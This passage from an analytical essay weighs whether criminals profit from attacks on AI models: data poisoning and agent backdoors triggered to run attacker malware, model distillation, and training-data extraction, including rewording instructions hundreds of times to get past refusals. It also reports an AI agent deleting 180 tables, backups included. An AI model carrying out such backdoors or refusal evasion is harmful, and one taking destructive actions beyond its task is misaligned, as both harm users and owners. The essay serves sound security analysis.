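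Before any further training, the poison worked well. When it made up 0.001% of the text, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted brand 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After the training that turns a model into an assistant, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, a gap that small may be noise. Raising the share of poisoned text a hundredfold did little to strengthen the effect, which faded more in large models than in small ones.

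The largest model's training text ran to about 52 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. If a comment is about 50 tokens long, even the lowest dose, 0.001% of the text, is roughly 10,000 comments. At the survival rates in the table, a spammer would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many through. His client would then wait months for the model to develop a preference too slight to notice. The client could instead buy fake reviews or search-engine spam and see results within days. Some companies also already plant favourable instructions for AI assistants on their own web pages.

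### Taking over an agent

A backdoor in an agent could be worth far more, because an agent can act on its user's computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that type commands for their users. They poisoned only the data used in the first stage of training. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored agent would download and run a program the attacker chose, which could steal passwords or lock the victim's files.

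In the most successful version, the trigger was text that would occur naturally on the target company's computers. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests. It almost never did so without the trigger, and it performed as well as a clean agent on ordinary tasks. The backdoor grew stronger as models got larger, whereas brand preference grew weaker. This is probably because ordinary training examples hardly ever contain the trigger and so don't correct the response to it, while an assistant's training includes many general questions and answers that can correct a brand preference.

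This is the most worrying result so far, but the poisoned 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. At the survival rate for comments, an attacker would have to post nearly 13 million comments to get that many through, even if each could hold a whole document. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents with an odd string of characters as the trigger, and in a single training run the agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests. They did not test the natural trigger with so few documents.

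An odd string has another drawback as a trigger, because the attacker must place it where the agent will read it. If he can do that, he can write instructions there instead and try prompt injection without poisoning anything. He avoids this step only if victims supply the trigger themselves.

The planted documents would also give defenders something to look for, because each must contain the web address where the agent fetches the program. Once somebody traces the first theft to that address, network operators can block it everywhere and developers can search their data for it. Hu and colleagues suggest restricting what agents may do and asking a person to confirm risky commands, which would stop the attack whatever the trigger. The attacker has to hope that nobody takes these precautions in the year or more between planting the documents and collecting the money.

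### Sabotage, and the trouble with waiting

Graf and colleagues also consider an attacker who makes a model answer with nonsense whenever a certain topic comes up. A criminal might demand money from the developer in return for revealing the trigger. But the developer has no reason to believe him until he demonstrates the trigger, and once he does, the developer can block it.

A thief with a list of stolen passwords can sell it the same day, at a poor price, to someone better at emptying accounts. Someone who poisons training data can't sell his work that early, because no buyer can check whether it works until a developer has collected the poisoned pages and released a model trained on them. He has to fund himself until then, and afterward he must still carry out the theft or find a client.

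In an invented example, the poison has an even chance of passing each of five steps: being collected, getting through the filters, surviving later training, reaching a product worth attacking, and being triggered by someone the attacker can profit from. Its chance of passing all five is 1 in 32. If the prize is $10,000 and half is lost in cash-out, the attack earns $156 on average, or $96 after the $60 for domains. The stolen logins in the opening example earned $1,000, and sooner. For the attack to earn as much on average, the prize would have to be about $68,000.

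A backdoor in a widely used agent could easily be worth more than that, so a patient gang with money to spare might still find poisoning worthwhile. It is a poor choice for an ordinary criminal, who would have to learn how training data are made, wait a year or so, and probably never find out at which step the attempt had failed. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. The activists' tools have since put bad data into one, but the activists did not plan to make money from it.

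### Malware in a model file

A criminal can also reach victims through AI models without poisoning the training data. Some model file formats can contain code that runs on a person's computer as soon as they open the file. The criminal can hide ordinary malware in such a file and upload it to a website where people share models.

Hiding malware in a model file is a conventional attack, because it would work just as well if the file contained no working model. The model is bait, much like a pirated film. The attack also avoids almost every delay described above, because the malware doesn't have to survive filtering or later training, and the criminal can use the stolen passwords the same day. Malicious add-ons for AI agents avoid delays in a similar way. Counting these cases as data poisoning would make poisoning look far more attractive to criminals than it is.

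### Poisoners who do not need a buyer

Propagandists are paid to spread a message, so they don't need to make money from the model. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) describes the Pravda network as a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Yet The Decoder reported that one of the network's sites drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

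The sites have so few human readers that they may be meant for machines. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project raised this possibility in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, and called the practice "LLM grooming". Copying existing articles costs very little, so the network's owners might think it worth doing even for a small chance of influencing a chatbot.

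Researchers disagree about whether it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (2025), only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Alyukov and colleagues blame the repeated disinformation on "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published so little that most of what a chatbot can find is propaganda. An article in Lawfare argues that both data voids and deliberate seeding contribute.

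Both tests were small and used different questions, so the two rates are hard to compare. They also don't show how the claims reached the chatbots. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and one that links to a Pravda page most likely found it that way. In that case, the propaganda is closer to search-engine spam than to data poisoning. The tests are decent evidence that chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims, but there is little in them to suggest that the network has changed what any model learned.

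The material could still reach training data through Wikipedia, which developers value highly as training text. DFRLab found Wikipedia articles that cited the Pravda network's sites as sources (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025).

Artists poison data for a different reason. The tool Nightshade adds faint distortions to a picture so that a model trained on it learns to connect an artist's style with unrelated things. The paper *Nightshade* (2023) suggests that such tools might encourage AI companies to negotiate licences for the pictures they use. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt an image generator's response to a given prompt, and report that people downloaded the tool 250,000 times in the five days after its release. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, had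 almost nine million downloads combined, according to the University of Cambridge (2025).

Download counts are a poor measure of how much poison has reached a model, and companies can counter the poison. *LightShed* describes a method that detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and could remove the distortions. If a company cleans the pictures and trains on them, the artist has failed to keep her work out of the model. If it discards every picture the detector flags, she has succeeded, which may be all she wanted, whereas a criminal whose poison was discarded would earn nothing.

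## Copying a model through its public interface

Someone who copies a model through its query interface sees answers within seconds, while a poisoner may wait a year to learn whether the attack worked. Copying can also be cheap. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) put the cost of imitating an embedding model at under $300. These models turn text into lists of numbers that search software can compare, and companies such as OpenAI and Cohere charge for each use.

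A business that processes millions of documents could save money by using a copied model. A thief has no such workload, so to profit he has to persuade a business that does to buy a copy of uncertain quality from a stranger. Most of those known to have copied models through a public interface are companies that build models or researchers who study them. The shortage of buyers is probably the main reason few criminals do it.

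### One layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) copied the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They believe they were the first to take exact information of this kind from a commercial language model.

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose the next token it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 of them. It calculates those scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers:

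z = W · g(p)

Here p is the text so far, g(p) is the short internal list, W is the final layer, and z is the long list of scores. Babbage's internal list has 2,048 numbers.

Because all the scores come from the short internal list, they can't vary freely. If that list had only three numbers, an attacker who had collected three sufficiently different lists of scores could write every later one as a mixture of those three. An attacker who doesn't know the internal list's length can therefore find it by collecting score lists until new ones are only mixtures of those he already has, then counting how many he needed. The same score lists give him the final layer, W, in scrambled form, W·G, where G is a square table of numbers that he can't work out.

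OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fifth token, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary. Copying babbage's layer took up to 40 million of these very short queries.

The researchers estimated that the same attack would cost $2,000 on one version of GPT-3.5 and $8,000 on another. They did not carry it out, to protect the models, but they measured the length of the internal list in both, and OpenAI confirmed that the measurements were correct.

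The final layer is a small part of a model and can't generate text by itself. In LLaMA 7B, whose parameters are published, it accounts for about 131 million of roughly 7 billion parameters, or 2%. Its dimensions help a competitor guess the size of the whole model, and the layer might make some later attack easier. But Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extract more than one layer, so a thief who spent $12 on it would most likely not earn the money back.

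The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider can make the attack ten times as expensive by preventing users from raising scores and seeing probabilities in the same query, but some customers then lose a feature they had good reasons to use.

### What a working copy saves

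A more useful kind of copy imitates the whole model by learning from its answers. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether making such a copy costs less than collecting data, labelling it and training a model from scratch.

They worked through the costs for CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. Labelling them all at Amazon's price of 4 cents each would cost $2,400. An attacker with no suitable pictures can generate them with software, but the method they examined needs 20 million queries, so it would cost less than labelling only if each query cost less than $0.00012. An attacker who already has 3,000 of the real pictures could pay up to 80 cents per query and stay within $2,400, but could also have Amazon label those pictures for $120.

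The accuracy of a copy depended more on having the right pictures than on how the attacker queried the model. The original model classified 95.5% of test pictures correctly. A copy made with 10% of the original's training pictures reached 79.2%, and one made with half of them reached 92.1%. Copies trained on the original model's answers were no better than copies trained on the true labels, so the attacker got only labels from the model. Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the threat, because the attacker's costs are comparable to the victim's. They allow for exceptions such as medical data, where labels are expensive.

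Their experiments covered models that classify pictures and sentences, and the result may not carry over fully to chatbots. Even for image classifiers, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers still test extraction in ways that are hard to compare. A label for a picture costs 4 cents, while a chatbot's answer may be three pages of working code that would take an engineer a day to write. A company could save a great deal by collecting such answers, even if it learned nothing else about the model. It would still have to know which questions to ask, which is a large part of what AI laboratories pay their researchers for.

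### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, three American companies complained publicly that others were distilling their models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

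Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers had gone through resellers who ran large networks of fake accounts and replaced each account when it was banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. The distillation requests focused on coding, reasoning and tool use. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

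Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which it normally summarises for users. Google said it caught the attempt in real time. It attributed the model extraction it had seen to private companies and researchers around the world. In 2025 it observed no direct attacks on leading models by the state-backed groups it tracks.

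In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American laboratories (quoted in Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). OpenAI said that Chinese developers hid their location behind third-party routers and now combined copied answers with large-scale data cleaning and further training.

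Anthropic's later figures, published in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), were much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them by company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | When |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | reported February |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reported February |
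| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reported February |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June and July |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to American lawmakers, citing 28.8 million exchanges. That figure covers a period that overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added together.

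The September report also alleged that, about 300,000 times in ten days, Moonshot secretly passed a customer's question to Claude and showed the customer Claude's answer. If so, Moonshot could use the same query to serve a customer and to produce a training example.

That month three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies and claimed that distillation was the core of their development work. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The dates as printed don't fit, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period ended and months after R1 first came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

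### Replies, and doubts about the word "attack"

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Moonshot later told Chinese media that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from design changes, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the American government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

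In private, Chinese officials took a softer line. They told American officials in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against cases that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments. This account comes from *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation that The Straits Times published in November 2026.

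Critics doubt that "attack" is the right word. Distillation is not illegal, as Reuters points out, and it uses answers that the model would give any customer. Google acknowledges that the practice does not usually put ordinary users at risk. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the companies complaining have themselves been accused of training on other people's work without permission, including pirated books. It adds that an American company, Thinking Machines, reportedly used a Moonshot model to produce early training data for its own model.

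Anthropic's figures deserve some caution, because it competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, which it argues these campaigns help justify. The fake accounts are the least debatable part of its complaint, because lying about who you are to get an account is a conventional attack whether or not it is acceptable to train a model on the answers.

How much the accused companies gained is also unclear. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work described it as one factor among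 several, including better engineering and data.

### Making copying harder

The US agencies advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Shafran and colleagues had tested a similar idea on classifiers by giving false answers to inputs unlike the original training data. Attackers who depended on such inputs generally got worse copies, while those with plenty of real data were much less affected. The method also has a drawback: customers who are wrongly suspected get worse answers than they paid for.

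Anthropic reported that Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, but turned to the older Opus 4.6 when Fable's defences proved harder to beat. In October, Anthropic also began to stop users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

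These measures may have slowed at least one competitor. Zhipu had planned to release its next leading model, GLM-5.5, in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites one anonymous person familiar with the matter, who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Zhipu did not immediately comment.

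The same person expected a new American rule to delay the model further. Since 19 November, the US Commerce Department has required licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on computing power threaten the large training runs behind new ones. By early December, OpenAI had also reported stopping an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

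### The same answers in two pairs of hands

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be reused. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve one of Alibaba's models.

Somebody who wants ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each needs 20 billion output tokens. A million output tokens from Fable cost $50, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), so the full price would be $1 million. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that Chinese resellers offer access to Claude at 70% to 90% below official prices. At 80% off, the answers would cost $200,000. The other figures below are invented.

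| | AI laboratory | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Computing power for training | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Engineers | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Return | $5,000,000 saved on examples written by experts | $200,000 from two months of sales |
| Profit | $4,500,000 | −$700,000 |

The laboratory uses its own computers and staff, while the criminal has to rent computers and recruit people who could earn good money honestly. But even if he could match the laboratory's costs, he would still lose $300,000. The laboratory puts the answers straight into a product it already sells, so it has no cash-out problem. The criminal has to avoid the owner's lawyers while finding customers for a model with no company behind it.

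Being caught halfway also hurts a criminal more than it hurts a laboratory. A laboratory that loses its accounts after collecting five million answers can still train on them, while the criminal may be left with a model that nobody wants.

Some middlemen do make money from extraction. Uren describes resellers who log their customers' questions and Claude's answers and sell the logs to Chinese model developers as training data. The logs cost almost nothing to produce because the customers have already paid for the queries. The resellers don't need to train a model, and their buyers know how to use the logs. This is probably the closest thing to a profitable criminal trade in extraction, although it depends on an existing business in selling access. Buyers also avoid much of the risk of detection, since the conversations come from real users and don't look like a distillation campaign.

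A criminal who only wants to use a capable model has easier options than copying one, such as using stolen access keys or bypassing a commercial model's safety rules. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as running its own model, actually relied on commercial models whose safety rules had been bypassed.

### Free models and the price of a stolen one

Anyone selling a stolen copy has to compete with free models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download and run. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. According to an article in Just Security, Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, but this compares countries rather than open and closed models, and some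 Chinese models are closed.

With a four-month lead, a thief who starts copying a new model on the day of its release has four months before buyers can get something equally good for free. If he needs two months to collect answers and train on them, he has two months left to sell the copy, which is the figure used in the table. To break even, he would have to earn $450,000 a month instead of $100,000. His copy would probably also be worse than the original, because distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. If it is four months behind the original, it is worth no more than the free model on the day he finishes it.

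Distillation by competitors makes the thief's position even worse. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so if their developers have distilled Claude and GPT as extensively as the American companies allege, they are giving away a version of what the thief hopes to sell.

People have more reason to copy a specialised model that has no free equivalent, such as one trained on a company's private financial records. Google thinks a commercial competitor might target such a model. The competitor could query it directly or pay a criminal to do so. A criminal might also want a copy for his own use. With a good copy of a bank's fraud detector, he could test payments in private until he found some that passed. He would not need a buyer, but the copy would be worth making only if simpler ways of avoiding the detector had stopped working.

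### Breaking in to take the weights

An intruder who downloads the weights from a company's computers gets the exact model instead of an imitation. This attack suits states better than criminals. GLM-5.5 reportedly has about 3 trillion parameters, which would fill roughly three terabytes at one byte each, and the thief has to move all of that out unnoticed. A state can spend a year on the intrusion, and its hackers seldom face arrest. It doesn't have to sell the weights, because it can run the model on its own computers or pass it to companies at home. A criminal would need a buyer who has enough computing power to run the model and is willing to hold stolen property that the owner and the police are looking for. He could instead threaten to publish the weights unless the company pays, but he could make the same kind of threat with a stolen customer database, and those are much smaller and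 easier to find at other companies.

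## Recovering private data from a trained model

A criminal who wants customer records can steal the database that holds them, or try to extract them from a model trained on them, because models memorise some of their training data. In 2023 researchers recovered passages of ChatGPT's training text for about 2 cents each. In 2026 a security company investigated a thief who had spent a similar amount on AI tools for each stolen payment card. Since the costs are similar, criminals probably steal cards rather than memorised text because cards are much easier to sell.

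### Inversion, membership and memorised text

Model inversion infers private information from a model's answers, as in the earlier example of the face-recognition lock. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' files to recommend doses of a blood thinner, using age, weight and a genetic marker. Someone who knows a patient's age, weight and dose can try each version of the marker in the model and see which one produces that dose.

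Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. A model usually predicts text from its training data better than similar text that wasn't in it. If an HIV clinic trained a model on its files, an employer with a copy of a job applicant's medical notes could run them through the model. An unusually good prediction would suggest that the applicant had been a patient there.

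Both attacks could seriously harm the victim, but they reveal only one fact at a time, about someone the attacker already knows a lot about. A blackmailer might pay for that fact, but the attacks don't scale because each victim requires separate research.

The third attack makes a model reproduce its training text word for word. This differs from model extraction, which copies the model itself. ChatGPT, for example, once printed a real person's email signature, including contact details. Only this attack recovers text in bulk, so it is the one to compare with ordinary data theft.

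### Ten thousand passages for $200

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It repeated the word several hundred times and then began producing other text. Most of this was nonsense, but a small share was copied directly from the training data.

The researchers suspect that repeating a word had the same effect as the marker that separates documents during training. A model learns to ignore everything before that marker, so ChatGPT may have stopped behaving like an assistant and begun a new web page. They found signs of this in another model, LLaMA 7B, but did not prove it for ChatGPT. Repeating "company" made ChatGPT release training text 164 times as often as repeating "know" did.

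"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" reports recovering more than 10,000 different memorised passages from ChatGPT for $200. A passage counted as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row, about 38 words, matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text. The paper estimates that a bigger budget would yield at least ten times as many passages.

Much of the recovered text was dull. The longest passage, at over 4,000 characters, was a website's terms of service. Other passages were copyright notices, fragments of code and alphabetical lists of countries. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' summary, prints in full two of the longest passages, a financial research firm's legal disclaimer and a routine script for training a classifier.

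The researchers searched 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs for names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details, and found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them. The same share may not hold for the 10,000 passages. Elsewhere the paper refers to "dozens of individuals", which sounds like much less personal data.

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. SecurityWeek reported that the attack no longer worked, and according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*, ChatGPT now flagged such requests as a violation of its terms of service. The fix was incomplete at first. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reports that a version of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's cloud still ran on into random text, though it was unclear whether any of it was training data.

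Nasr and colleagues call this fix a patch because it blocks one request but leaves the memorised text in the model. They are right that somebody may find another way to extract that text. But a criminal would have to find it himself, and the repeated-word attack had failed on every other commercial model the researchers tried. He would be developing a new method for one product, whose owner could block it within weeks of noticing it.

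### Whole books from commercial models

Later work recovered far longer passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly as the original did, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers resubmitted the instruction with random changes to its spelling and word order until one version worked.

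These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel. The costs cover only the requests to continue.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Versions tried to get past refusal | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 |

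The scoring was strict, ignoring any matching passage shorter than 100 words, but the table still shows the attack's best results. The researchers tried 13 books, most of which another model was known to have memorised, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced nearly all of four books, two of which were out of copyright. The researchers warned the four companies on 9 September 2025, and three months later the method still worked on some of the systems. The companies have since replaced all four models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

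The same experiment shows how far outsiders can test whether a commercial model trained on a particular text. The usual tests need the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which chat interfaces seldom reveal. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, an outsider can instead treat that as evidence that it trained on the passage, because hardly anything else would explain the match. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none of the models could continue it. But a model's failure to continue a book proves very little about whether it trained on that book. It may have done so without memorising the text, or it may have memorised the text but refuse to recite it, as GPT-4.1 often did at the end of the first chapter.

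Extracting popular books gives a thief little encouragement, because language models are much more likely to reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data. Harry Potter is all over the internet, while a patient's letter to her doctor might appear there once, if at all. The easiest text to recover therefore tends to be the least secret, and a thief could buy the book in paperback for less than the $119.97 it cost to extract.

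### The goods that card thieves sell

Card thieves already have a large and orderly market. The *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* from Recorded Future, which sells fraud intelligence to banks, counted more than 142 million stolen card records for sale on criminal marketplaces in 2025, 19% fewer than the year before.

The victim's email address or phone number came with 82% of the cards stolen from online purchases. A card record also includes an expiry date, and its first digits identify the bank, so a buyer can see much of what he is getting. Services on the messaging app Telegram test whether cards work, and they handled at least 27 million records that year. Many records are fresh because they come from skimmers, malicious scripts that copy a shopper's details as she pays. Recorded Future found more than 10,500 infected shopping sites in 2025.

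An attacker who extracts memorised text from a model can't ask for specific data, such as working phone numbers in Ohio, and has to take whatever the model produces. The text is also old. When Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, the model gave September 2021 as the date of its last knowledge update.

Recovered data is also hard to check. A language model can invent a convincing name and phone number, so the researchers compared its output with their collection of web text, which took three weeks of computing on one very large machine. This method can confirm only details that are already public. If a model revealed a secret, the thief would find no match and could not easily tell the secret from an invention.

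A criminal could filter the output with a form of membership inference, as Nasr and colleagues did. They compared how well ChatGPT predicted a passage with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it, since text that the model predicts well but the program can't shrink much is probably memorised. At the loosest setting, just over 30% of the passages turned up in a manual web search. That is good enough for research, but a buyer would probably want a higher proportion to be real.

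### 600,000 cards in one campaign

On 22 September 2026 the security company Gambit Security described an attacker who had used AI agents to break into online shops. @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担* (2026) reports that Gambit obtained the server where the attacker kept tools, logs and stolen data. Gambit found that the attacker had launched 105 attacks in six days, and confirmed breaches at 27 companies. Two of those companies together lost more than 600,000 unexpired card records, 79% of which were for cards issued in the United States.

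These were conventional attacks in which AI agents found ordinary flaws in shop websites and used them to take control of the servers. In one case, the agents reached a database of encrypted card numbers and the means to decrypt them. A person used the agents as tools, directing them with 1,951 short instructions in Chinese, according to TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* (2026).

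The agents were also clumsy. At a bicycle retailer, one of them tried to delete its own temporary tables and deleted 180 tables in all, including the owner's backups. A thief who wants to keep collecting cards unnoticed has good reason to avoid such mistakes.

Gambit put the total AI bill at $12,000 to $18,000. News reports often quote $25 per target, but @IT points out that this was the average cost of a scan for weaknesses. It leaves out the work of breaking in.

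A similar case followed two months later. The security company SOCRadar found a server holding 737,793 card numbers from payment companies, 184,965 of them with the security code. TechRadar's *Thousands of Visa and Mastercard payment cards and CVVs stolen* (2026) put the cost of the AI at a few hundred dollars. SOCRadar called 400,250 of the cards valid, but according to iTnews' *AI agents helped steal 93,000 Australian card numbers*, this meant only that the numbers had passed structural checks. Nobody had asked the card networks whether the accounts were still open. Gambit and SOCRadar both sell security services, and their figures come from servers that only they have examined.

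### The cost of a saleable record

The table compares the 2023 attack on ChatGPT with the September 2026 thefts, using the top of Gambit's range. The figures for spending, passages and cards come from the two cases, but the shares are assumptions.

| | Text from ChatGPT | Stolen cards |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on queries or AI tools | $200 | $18,000 |
| Items obtained | 10,000 passages | 600,000 cards |
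| Cost per item | 2 cents | 3 cents |
| Share worth selling (assumed) | 1.69% | 50% |
| Saleable records | 169 | 300,000 |
| Cost per saleable record | $1.18 | 6 cents |

The calculation for the text assumes that 16.9% of the passages contain personal details, as in the outputs the researchers tested, and that one in ten of those is current and hard enough to find elsewhere to sell. The second assumption is generous, because the researchers had matched every passage to text already on the web. If the attack exposed only 50 people, which would fit "dozens", and one in ten was worth selling, each sellable record would cost $40. The calculation for the cards assumes that half still work when a buyer tries them.

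Both columns leave out labour and server costs. The text column also leaves out the cost of discovering the attack and checking the results, while the card column assigns the whole AI bill to two of the 27 companies. These differences probably make the text look better in the comparison than it should.

The last row is also each seller's break-even price. If a record of either kind sold for 10 cents, the card thief would take in $30,000 and make a $12,000 profit, while the seller of memorised text would take in $17 and lose $183. The real price of a contact detail may be close to zero. Recorded Future found that criminals gave away another 142 million card records in 2025, partly to advertise their marketplaces, and many of them included contact information.

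A higher price helps the card thief more because he has far more records to sell. At $1.18 a record, the text seller would only recover his $200, while the card thief would make $336,000. The text seller could send more queries, but he would get mostly public text and give OpenAI more chances to notice him.

### Litigants, auditors and researchers

The people who gain from memorised text don't need to sell it. For example, an author suing an AI company may want proof that its model can reproduce her book. Thieves have little use for text that is already public or that they can't check against an original, but she has the original and can use the match as evidence even if the text is public.

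Evidence that a model reproduces copyrighted work could be worth a great deal to plaintiffs. According to Ahmed and colleagues, American courts had decided two copyright cases over AI training by January 2026, and held that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Both courts noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of a model reproducing their work. In a case against OpenAI, a German court ruled that both the memorised text inside a model and the text it produces can infringe copyright, though OpenAI's appeal was still pending.

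An author who spends $120 to recover 95.8% of her novel fills the gap those American judges pointed to. The defendant may reply that no ordinary reader would try 258 misspelled instructions and then send 480 requests to get a novel. Courts consider how easily the text can be extracted from a model, so the results from Gemini and Grok, which required no tricks, might be stronger evidence.

Auditors gain too, because a company may pay them to find leaks before its customers do. But they may need access to more than the public version of a model. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 passages that they knew ChatGPT had memorised and gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while a related OpenAI model with less chatbot training completed 75%. An auditor who tested only ChatGPT would have reported far less memorisation than there was.

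Researchers can publish successful attacks on training data, which helps explain why the literature contains so many of them even though there is no sign of a market for the recovered data.

### Models trained on private files

Criminals might have more reason to attack a model fine-tuned on private files. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised collection, such as a hospital's patient notes or a law firm's correspondence. These files are unpublished and valuable, and contain little boilerplate such as terms-of-service pages. Nasr and colleagues advise against using language models for privacy-sensitive purposes "without extreme safeguards". They also found that models memorise more when developers train them on the same data several times, which could easily happen with a small collection.

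The attack on ChatGPT provides very little evidence about models fine-tuned on private data. Two OpenAI models had memorised the same passages even though they had probably been fine-tuned differently, which suggests that the passages came from the general training before fine-tuning. How much of a hospital's fine-tuning data a criminal could recover is an open question.

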